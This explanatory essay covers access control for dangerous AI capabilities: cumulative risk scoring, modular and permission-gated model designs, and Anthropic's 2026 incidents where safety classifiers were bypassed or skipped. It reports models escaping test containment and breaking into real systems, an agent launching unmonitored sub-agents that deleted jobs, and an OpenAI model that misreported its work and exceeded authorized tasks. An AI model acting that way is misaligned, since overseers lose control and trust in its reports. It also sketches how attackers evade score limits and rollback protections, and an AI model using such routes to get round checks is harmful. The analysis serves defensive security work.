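Here r_t is the risk of the latest request, w_t is the reliability of that evidence, and ρ is the share of the old score that carries over. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and each of the attacker's questions adds 0.2. A gate that blocks single requests at 0.5 would allow all of them. But the running score rises from 0.2 to 0.38 and then 0.54, and it passes 1 at the seventh question, where a limit of 1 would catch the attacker.

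The attacker can avoid that limit by asking ten harmless questions after each risky one, which shrinks the old score so much that the total never reaches 0.3. Starting a new session is even easier, because the score resets to zero.

A running score for each user would have to carry over between sessions and decline with time rather than with the number of requests. It would need separate totals for subjects such as hacking and biology, so that unrelated questions didn't add up. It would also have to cover a long period, because Anthropic expects a novice's biological weapons project to take dozens of queries over weeks or months. Since June the company has kept all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A developer could keep the score after deleting the text, but a reviewer could then no longer check what had raised it.

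Keeping a running total for each user conflicts with the privacy measures in SAGE, which regularly changes the pseudonyms in its records to make them harder to link to a person. The total also doesn't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester, who might pass the limit in a single morning. A high total is therefore a reason for a review or tighter limits.

An attacker with five free accounts could also divide the questions among them and keep each account's total low. To add the totals together, the developer would have to know that one person held all five accounts, which would bring back the identity checks that this approach was supposed to make less important.

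## The case for building access control into the model

Both versions of the flaw-finding model share the same weights, so an attacker who finds one prompt that the classifiers miss can use every ability of the full version. Some researchers therefore want to build access control into the model itself. If the part of the model that writes exploits isn't used for public requests, an attacker who gets past the classifiers only reaches a model that is bad at writing exploits.

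The most direct way to get such a model is *data filtering*, which means leaving texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data. But filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants a public version and four others, each with a different sensitive subject, has to train five models. Anthropic considers this too expensive for the largest models. Researchers have tried three ways to get a similar result from a single model.

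### Knowledge in removable modules

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of weights that transforms the numbers passing through it. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, restrict which weights each text may adjust. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), has five steps:

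1. The developer labels each training text as general or as belonging to one sensitive domain.
2. Every layer gets a large core block and a small extra block, or module, for each domain.
3. When a text is about virology, the core and the virology module both run. The program always adjusts the module, but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
4. When a text is general, the program adjusts the core. One time in five it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
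5. In service, the developer switches on only the modules that the user may have.

With four domains, the output of a layer is then

core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + m₃ × nuclear(h) + m₄ × code(h)

where h stands for the numbers entering the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A member of the public would get four zeros, and a vetted security firm would get m₂ = 1. Four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run.

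The domains in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The models had 50 million to 5 billion parameters, or weights.

A smaller experiment used children's stories, with four topics as the sensitive domains. In one opening, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

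The table compares several methods on these stories against an ordinary model trained on all of them. A score of 0.77 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did after 77% of its training. *Unlearning* means training a finished model further to make it worse at a subject.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
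| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model trained on filtered data scores 0.78 even on the topics missing from its training data, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. GRAM's 0.77 is therefore about as low as anyone could expect. Unlearning seems to work at first, but a little retraining on the removed topics restores almost all of the model's performance on them.

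On the four real domains, GRAM again came close to data filtering, using a fifth of the training compute that filtering needs to produce five versions. Retraining again reversed most of the unlearning. A simpler method did about as well. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a small add-on, or *adapter*, for each domain. But the adapters interfered with one another when all were on, while GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone.

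### One model at several privilege levels

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply least privilege to the calculations inside a model. They set four requirements for a *least-privilege language model*:

- The operator can set one model to different privilege levels, precisely and reversibly.
- A lower level really restricts the calculations that the model can carry out.
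- The trade-off between privilege and usefulness is stable enough to optimise.
- A lower level affects some tasks and some parts of the model more than others.

In one design, a monitor collects signals about each request, an allocator chooses a privilege level, and an enforcer applies it inside the model. The model's layers multiply their inputs by matrices, or tables of weights. The enforcer rewrites each matrix as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and at privilege level g it uses only the first g pieces.

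For example, take a matrix with two pieces, one that adds its two inputs and one that subtracts the second from the first. Level 2 uses both pieces, so the input (5, 3) gives (8, 2). Level 1 leaves out the subtracting piece, so the same input gives (8, 0). A prompt can change the layer's input, but the second number will still be 0. Other layers might still compute the difference, though.

Cutting pieces out of a finished model ruins it, so Rauba and colleagues first retrain the model to work at every level. At each training step, they run it once with all the pieces and once with a random smaller number of them.

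The tested models had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One task was to find a short string of letters inside a longer one. The smallest model was right almost every time with all 896 pieces and 78% of the time with 56. An allocator that started with 56 pieces and added more whenever the model was uncertain reached 90% accuracy, using 178 pieces on average.

That allocator grants less privilege on easy questions, but it would be poor at controlling access. A request for a new exploit is hard, so the model would probably be uncertain and the allocator would grant more privilege. Access control also requires information about who is asking, and in these tests the allocator's only input was the request.

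Rauba and colleagues also searched for cuts that would lower a model's performance only on chosen subjects. In the smallest model, they found combinations of cuts that lowered its score on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together, with little effect on computer science, mathematics or physics. This is closer to what a developer would need, although answering exam questions is much easier than designing a weapon.

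### Experts behind an authorisation bit

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores run. Ordinary training does not reliably sort subjects into separate experts, so switching off an existing expert would not remove a subject cleanly.

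Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, freeze a finished model, add 16 private experts to each of two layers, and train only those experts and the part of the router that scores them. A trusted service outside the model sends an authorisation bit with each request, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and nothing the user writes can change it. The system treats a missing or malformed bit as 0.

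The system applies the bit before the router chooses. Suppose a layer runs the two experts with the highest scores, and the request is unauthorised:

| Expert | Group | Router's score | Score after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B | Public | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | Private | 3.0 | −∞ |
| D | Private | 0.7 | −∞ |

A and B run, even though C had the highest score. An authorised request gets the opposite mask, so C and D run. The mask has to come first because the router's scores depend on the text, which an attacker controls.

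Huang and Singh tested a 30-billion-parameter model in 64 scenarios, including users who posed as administrators and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access. Separate counters attached to the experts matched the system's own logs.

They also put a similar switch on an adapter. With permission denied, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times, only 0.04% as often as with permission granted. A setting marked "off" therefore does not prove that nothing ran.

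### Taking no part, and not having the ability

Huang and Singh separate two easily confused claims: that the private experts took no part in an answer, and that the model cannot do the task without them.

When the bit is 0, the private experts have a score of −∞, so they are never among the highest-scoring experts and never run, whatever the prompt. A developer can therefore guarantee that they took no part, provided that the trusted computing base, meaning everything the guarantee depends on, works correctly. Here that includes the identity service, the code that turns the bit into a mask, the routing code, and the rule that prevents one user's stored calculations from being reused for another. If an intruder controls any of these, the guarantee no longer holds.

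Testing can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A failed attempt to draw the ability out shows only that one method failed, and nobody can try every method. The frozen public model may already have the ability, as Huang and Singh's results illustrate. Their private experts specialised in using software tools. On one set of tasks, authorised requests succeeded 61% of the time, against 56% for the original public model. On another, the figures were 72% and 51%. On a third set, which they kept sealed until the end, the figures were 14.4% and 15%, so the people locked out by the mask lost nothing on those tasks, even though the mask worked every time.

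The distinction also applies to the other two methods. A developer can be certain that GRAM's virology module was off, or that a layer used only its first 64 pieces, but needs separate evidence to determine whether the rest of the model can still help with virology.

Rauba and colleagues looked inside a model for evidence that an ability had been removed, not just hidden. They asked the model whether sets of brackets were balanced, but told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon. At high privilege, a probe could still read the correct answer from the model's internal numbers, so the instruction had only hidden the ability. With 64 pieces or fewer, the probe did little better than chance. This is better evidence of removal than a refusal, but a different probe might have found the answer. They accept that further training or carefully adapted prompts may recover a suppressed ability.

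The choice of method for the flaw-finding model depends on where its skill came from. If the developer added the skill late, in separate training, it could confine that training to private experts. If the skill came from the general training data, the public experts would already have it, and the developer would have needed to keep it out of the core from the start, as GRAM is designed to do.

### Models that need a key

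Other schemes make the whole model useless to anyone without a key. In some, the model works only on inputs the user has first processed with a secret. Others change some of the weights and use the original values as the key.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route. The method picks the 5% of a model's internal units with the largest weights, saves those weights as the key, and replaces them with zeros. An authorised user restores them. When the owner updates the model, only the key changes, so the rest of the model stays locked. One image recogniser with 100 categories was right 89% of the time with its key and 1% of the time without it, which is no better than guessing. Under three earlier schemes, updating the locked model for the same task undid the lock, and the model was right between 76% and 87% of the time without the key.

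Wang and colleagues say that this is not a cryptographic key. A cryptographic key is a short random number. Without it, a well-encrypted file looks like noise, and a nearly correct key is as useless as a wrong one. Here, 95% of the model is visible, and zeros mark the missing values. Those values are not random, so an attacker can train replacements for them. Using a fifth as much data of the same kind as the original, attackers raised the accuracy of the 100-category model from 1% to 6%, and that of two 10-category models from 10% to 27% and 28%.

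The key is also large. For two terabytes of weights, a 5% key would be about 100 gigabytes, compared with 32 bytes for a typical encryption key. Encryption protects a stored file better, but it stops helping once someone has the decrypted weights. A usage key could still protect a copy that leaks without the missing values. However, the key locks or unlocks the whole model at once, so a developer can't use it to give the public a useful model without the dangerous part. Wang and colleagues have not tested it on models that generate text.

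### Scale, leaks and retraining

All this evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones developers now restrict. GRAM's largest model had 5 billion parameters, and each of the two largest sizes had only one training run. Huang and Singh used a larger model but changed just two of its layers.

GRAM's results are encouraging, though, because the gap widened as the models grew. Performance on a removed domain fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size, as it did with data filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can also learn from other texts, while larger models learn more domain-specific knowledge. They have not tested whether the trend continues in the largest models, or whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

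Sensitive knowledge can also leak into the core. The developer can reduce this by updating the core on sensitive texts less often, though this lowers quality somewhat. In the experiment with stories, never updating the core on these texts gave a score of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. Always updating it on them raised the scores to 0.97 and 0.89, so the core was better but kept much more of the knowledge that was meant to be removed.

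Missing labels also cause leaks, and nobody can label every text on the web correctly. GRAM leaked less than data filtering and adapters when half the training data had no labels. Its score on removed domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both other methods. Those methods treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the core learns from it. GRAM runs and adjusts every module on unlabelled text. It probably leaks less because the virology module, which already predicts such papers well, learns most of what is new in them.

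No labelling can separate subjects that depend on the same skills. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a forerunner of GRAM, measured how removing biology affected neighbouring subjects and general knowledge. For the same amount of biology forgotten, its method kept more of both than earlier ways of steering training did. But Roland and colleagues concede that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

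Hacking is a difficult case because finding a flaw is much like ordinary debugging. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of code. The tests measured how well the models predicted such papers, not whether they could break into anything. Even with the module off, a core that is good at programming might find flaws. A user could also paste the missing knowledge into a prompt.

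An attacker who has the weights can try to restore a removed ability by training the model further. Roland and colleagues tested this by retraining each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, or 1.3% of the tokens the domain had contributed to training at the main model size. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as data filtering did. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.

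Customers who only send requests can't retrain the model, so this matters mainly after theft or when a developer publishes the weights. A thief who takes the complete file doesn't need to retrain anything, because the file includes the modules. But a developer can delete the modules before publishing a model, which gives GRAM a use where accounts and classifiers can't help.

Training GRAM takes about as much computing power as training one ordinary model. In the main experiment, its four modules together added about a quarter to the model's 800 million parameters, but a request that uses one module runs only a small part of those added parameters. The engineering may be a bigger burden than the computing. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want the extra complexity. Some Anthropic researchers took part in the work, but the company has not used GRAM in any production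 model and isn't sure it ever will.

A developer also has to choose the domains before the main training starts. If it later discovers that some other ability is dangerous, it has no module to switch off and has to rely on vetting and classifiers until it trains a new model.

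## Whether every request passes through the gate

A classifier can score only the requests it receives, and vetting can exclude people only where the software checks who they are. All five views therefore assume complete mediation, meaning that every request is checked. A growing company can lose this without noticing, because each new vendor, test server or internal tool may add another route to the model. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show in unusual detail how this happens.

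### Eleven months without the filters

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to the models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges in that period. Most could hold open-ended conversations, according to The Next Web, whose article draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

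The cause was a single traffic flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so exchanges that should have raised an alarm left no record of one, and no reviewer saw them.

A developer has good reasons to want such a flag. The safety team for the flaw-finding model needs to see unfiltered answers to measure what the model can do. This justifies turning off blocking, but not logging. Cunningham and colleagues' newest system stopped about 0.05% of ordinary requests. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced some 66,000 alarms, or about 200 a day, even if every rater was honest. Somebody would probably have asked why the alarms were coming from contractors. With blocking on, the raters would also have complained about refusals. The flag prevented both the alarms and the complaints.

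The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the raters, and many vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor. A red-teaming job, which involves trying to get harmful answers out of a model, would have been enough.

### What the review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the figures behind this breakdown:

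| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

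The sample of red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part of this review. An attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would have produced transcripts much like those of the other red-teamers. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, and just one of the 378 was malicious, the chance that staff read it was about 8%. Sonnet 5 also read only the human side of each conversation, and a question can look innocent even when its answer is dangerous.

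Still, the review was possible, because the raw transcripts had survived even though the alarms had not.

The discovery also led Anthropic to change its risk rating. Its February 2026 report had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low while the gap was still open. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has corrected the February rating to low, and its August rating is low but not negligible.

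A second rating, for harm from misaligned models, also rose from very low to low in August, but for a different reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg News reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The users belonged to a private online forum and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They showed screenshots to Bloomberg and gave a live demonstration.

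One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. The worker then gave others access to the model, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor.

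The August risk report describes a similar case. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

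These accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve contractors and the same model in the same month, and the two weeks roughly match the time between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story. However, the press described one contractor's credentials and a good guess, while Anthropic described several contractors, a flaw and a key. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, also wrote that the group still had access, which is hard to reconcile with a 90-minute response unless the tip came around the time of publication. Anthropic has not publicly said that its account and Bloomberg's describe the same event. Until it does, the two accounts count as one known case of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

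### From a security scanner to Mercor

The breach at Mercor started two suppliers away. The security company Halborn traces it back to a tool that was supposed to make software safer:

1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws.
2. From there, they inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, gateway software that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way.
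3. Mercor used LiteLLM, and the malicious code gave the attackers credentials for Mercor's systems.
4. The attackers used those credentials to get into internal tools and steal data.

The stolen data included information about how Anthropic had set things up in the past. The forum group, which was separate from these attackers, used that information to guess where the new model was.

The Mercor breach helped the group find Mythos Preview, but they got in using the contractor's access. If the serving software had checked whether that contractor could use that particular model, it would have refused the group even after they guessed the address. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design applies here, since an address that outsiders can guess is no substitute for a check. LiteLLM's role is closer to the problem addressed by their principle of least common mechanism, because many companies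 shared the software and one compromise exposed them all.

### Which of the five views would have helped

Each failure broke a principle that was at least 50 years old.

| Failure | Principle |
|---|---|
| Raters' requests skipped the biological classifiers | Complete mediation |
| The same flag stopped the record of alarms | Compromise recording |
| People hired to rate answers could hold unfiltered, open-ended conversations | Least privilege |
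| Contractors could reach models outside their assigned work | Least privilege |
| Access depended partly on outsiders not knowing where a model was | Open design |

Better classifiers would not have helped in either case, because the blocking biological classifiers were off on both routes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

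Splitting custody of the weights would not have helped either, since nobody took them. Attestation would not have detected the flag, because a server can run exactly the approved software and still let flagged traffic through.

Vetting could have reduced the damage from both. Limits like those on the contractor in the earlier example would have made a stolen or shared credential much less useful, though they would not have stopped an approved person from showing a friend the answers. Checking 50,000 raters this carefully would be expensive, but a rater who only compares prepared answers doesn't need an open conversation, so the company could have reserved the careful checks for a smaller group.

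Dividing the powers would have helped if it had covered the flag. SAGE's fingerprint includes a model's routing, so an unfiltered route would have needed its own release manifest, with evidence that monitoring was ready for that route. However, nobody can submit a route for approval without knowing it exists, and in February Anthropic's own risk assessment left out the platforms. An approver could have marked monitoring as ready in good faith. A simpler way to divide the powers would have been to require a second person to approve each new use of the flag and to put a different team in charge of the logs.

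Control built into the model has the best default. Huang and Singh's system treats a missing authorisation bit as a refusal, so a request sent through a forgotten route would reach only the public experts, whereas the forgotten routes at Anthropic gave people more access than the public had. But an internal flag that set the bit to 1 would have recreated that gap. Nobody has shown that these methods work in the largest models.

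### What a clean review is worth

The feedback gap left 50,000 people with unfiltered access for eleven months, and a search of everything they typed found no clear misuse. This can be read as reassuring. Few people want to build a biological weapon, and those who do face many obstacles besides a chatbot's refusal.

But the raters had no particular reason to think that the filters were off. An attacker who doesn't know about an open route won't apply for a job to use it, so those months are weak evidence of what would have happened if the route had become known. The forum group is better evidence, because its members were looking for a way to reach an unreleased model, and they found one on the first day.

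Anthropic wrote that finding this gap made it think it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. That inference is right, because 400,000 exchanges a day went unchecked for up to eleven months before Anthropic noticed. If it had noticed quickly, it could reasonably have assumed that there were few other gaps.

Other developers may have the same problem. Anthropic disclosed its failures partly to prompt them to check for it, and The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have no such gaps, may not have found them, or may prefer not to discuss them.

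### How to find an unguarded route

The first step is to list every route to the model. It is better to start from the weights than from a list of products, which would leave out the feedback platforms. If machines can decrypt the weights only with a key from a key service, the service's records identify every machine that has a usable copy. Engineers can then trace the programs that call each machine, the credentials those programs use and the settings that change the checks.

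The developer can then send a test request down each route. The text should be harmless but written so that the classifiers must block it, and a pass requires both a refusal and an entry in the log. Suppose the flaw-finding model has 40 routes and five on/off settings that affect its filters. Five settings have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a complete test takes

40 × 32 = 1,280 requests

which a program could send every night. This would have exposed Anthropic's flag within a day, provided that the feedback platforms were on the list. (A proof that the checking code was correct would likewise have caught the flag only if it covered the flagged traffic.)

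The developer can find routes missing from the list by comparing the number of requests answered by the machines that run the model with the number scored by the classifiers. If the machines answered 10 million requests in a day and the classifiers scored 9.6 million, 400,000 requests bypassed the classifiers, which is about the average daily traffic on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The two counts have to come from separate systems, because otherwise one flag could remove a request from both.

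Searching old transcripts can also work, but one search may not be enough. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had found the three incidents. The office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could affirm there were no others.

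The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

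The larger search is good evidence about that kind of failure, but it covers only recorded traffic, and AI reviewers can miss incidents. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the most serious of the incidents, the ones that review transcripts afterwards missed it, accepting the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Monitors that check actions as they happen caught it reliably. The classifiers in Fable 5 would also have blocked the three main incidents if they had been running.

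Several gaps were discovered more or less by luck. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with access to very sensitive resources. That agent started others, which ran without monitoring or permission checks because of old instructions. Staff noticed only after one of these deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Thezvi, who describes the case, notes that Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of those machines.

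An outside auditor could test routes that the developer hasn't thought of, and would have less reason to accept a comforting explanation. The outside checks so far have been narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR using only the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact their review, although it redacted nothing. Their review did not cover the section about biological weapons. A METR staff member also attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

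METR has better terms for its investigation of the hacking incidents, which runs for at least eight weeks and includes access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. An audit of the gate would need similar access, plus permission to send test requests without warning and to see the traffic counts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.

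### What Anthropic changed

The feedback gap closed in April 2026. Early that month, Anthropic had also begun a general effort to strengthen its security. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as a response to more capable models and its own growing use of agents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

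Several of these changes address the weaknesses that contractors and forgotten routes exposed. For example, if services verify who is calling them, correctly guessing a model's location is less useful. But Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the hacking incidents happened in such evaluations.

After those incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs. It also asked outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their test environments from the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, the model itself should try to escape, as a test request to check what can get out. This should happen under close supervision and without internet access, so that people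 can fix any hole it finds.

Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. At the end of August, it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than these.

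## Who can withdraw a model, and whether the roles are separate in practice

A developer may discover a faulty filter or an unguarded route after people have started using a model. It can often repair the filter while the model runs. When it can't, someone needs the power to withdraw the model, and that power also needs limits.

### Replacing a live version

Suppose version 10 of the flaw-finding model has been live for two weeks when staff find a short prompt that gets past its filter every time. In Eslamimehr's design, SAGE, the controller has several milder responses, such as lowering request limits, disabling tools or requiring stronger authentication. If they aren't enough, it restores an earlier approved version, in this case version 9:

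1. It checks that the stored copy of version 9 has the approved hash, so that nobody can slip in an altered model.
2. It lets tool calls that are already running finish.
3. It revokes the tokens that route requests to version 10.
4. It switches traffic to version 9.
5. It signs a receipt for the change.

Running the sequence twice has the same effect as running it once, so staff can safely repeat the command if they aren't sure it worked. Version 10 needs a new release manifest before it can return, so an engineer can't just switch it back on once complaints subside.

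The second step is a compromise because cutting off an agent halfway through a database change could leave the database inconsistent, but the running tool call may be what staff want to stop. A developer could give calls a few seconds to finish and then end them. An abrupt stop does less harm in research work, where no customers depend on the model. OpenAI can halt a model's output in that setting within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

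Version 9 also needs an unexpired manifest on the day staff restore it, so a developer that stops testing version 9 when version 10 comes out may have no version to restore.

### Restoring a version with known faults

Whoever can restore an old version might restore a bad one. Suppose the developer revoked version 8 because the public could easily get exploits out of it. A corrupt employee with rollback power could invent an emergency in version 10 and bring back version 8, which was once genuinely approved. An outsider could also trick an honest employee into doing it, and Eslamimehr's proofs don't cover that kind of attack.

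Software updates have the same weakness, because an attacker who can't forge an update can still offer an old one with a known flaw. The Update Framework is a specification that protects against this. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all the popular systems for installing software on Linux. It divides signing among four roles, each of which can require several signatures, such as two out of three. The last column below assumes that a thief has enough keys to sign for that role but no other.

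| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for the other roles | Replace everyone else's keys |
| Targets | The list of approved files and their hashes | Write a bad list, but not publish it |
| Snapshot | The current number of each list | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | Make an old list look current until it expires |

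Only the timestamp key has to be online, because a program signs with it automatically. The others should stay offline, where an intruder on the network can't reach them.

For the flaw-finding model, the targets role would sign a numbered list of the versions that may run. The dates here are invented:

| List | Signed | Versions allowed | List expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 January | 8 | 1 April |
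| 21 | 1 February | 9 | 1 May |
| 22 | 1 March | 9 and 10 | 1 June |

When version 10 fails on 15 March, the engineer on call can switch to version 9 at once, because list 22 still allows it. The engineer can't switch to version 8 and has no key to change the list. To withdraw version 10, the holders of the targets keys then sign a newer list, 23, which allows only version 9, and the snapshot and timestamp roles sign the records that publish it.

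An attacker who wants to bring back version 8 might send the machines list 20, which has genuine signatures and doesn't expire until April. But each machine stores the number of the last list it accepted, in this case 23, and rejects any list with a lower number.

A new machine has no floor yet, so it depends on expiry dates. If each timestamp lasts one day, the one issued with list 20 expired long ago. But a thief with the timestamp key could sign a new one, and the machine might then accept list 20 until the list or its snapshot expired. The developer can prevent this by making these files expire sooner, or by installing the current floor on every new machine.

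An attacker could also mount a *freeze attack* by blocking list 23, so that the machines keep running version 10 under list 22. The floor doesn't prevent this, because 22 is the highest number the machines have received, but they can detect a problem after a day without a fresh timestamp. The framework leaves the response to whoever uses it. Under fail-safe defaults the machines would stop serving the model, so a day-long fault in the signing service would also take the product offline. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regularly re-signing the timestamp the most controversial part of the framework because it addresses such a narrow threat, though the threat is less narrow for a developer that may need to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

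An attacker can also exploit the minimum version number that machines accept. In a *fast-forward attack*, someone with stolen keys raises the version numbers so far that every genuine update looks old. To recover, the root role replaces the snapshot and timestamp keys, and the machines then discard the records they had stored under the old keys.

All of this depends on correct code. According to Cybersecurity Help, one implementation of the framework, written in Go, incorrectly checked for rollback in every role except root, so attackers could make it install older software. An intruder who controls a serving machine could also remove the check. If the service that releases the keys for the weights also enforced the floor, that machine still couldn't decrypt version 8.

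### The case that a company can check itself

Requiring several people to sign off does little if one executive can tell them all what to sign. However, a good recent example supports the view that separating roles within a company can work.

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that it did worse than the previous version in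 two safety evaluations. The press reports did not identify the evaluations.

OpenAI therefore lost a major product at an awkward moment because of the tests, though no law or regulator required it to act on them. That month the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that it acknowledged this hurt its competitive position. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release.

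Internal reviewers also have practical advantages. They can see unreleased models, confidential data and the history of earlier decisions, and they can start work months before an outsider would hear that a model exists.

But the Astra decision doesn't show who would have prevailed in a disagreement. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Nothing public suggests that management wanted to release Astra and gave way. Management also had other reasons to hold the model back. An agent that misreports its own work is a poor product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because two of its models had escaped containment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

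### The case for outsiders

The same management appoints the people who hold all five powers, sets their pay, and can replace them or change the rules they apply. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but OpenAI sets the threshold that it is subject to. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right that year to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

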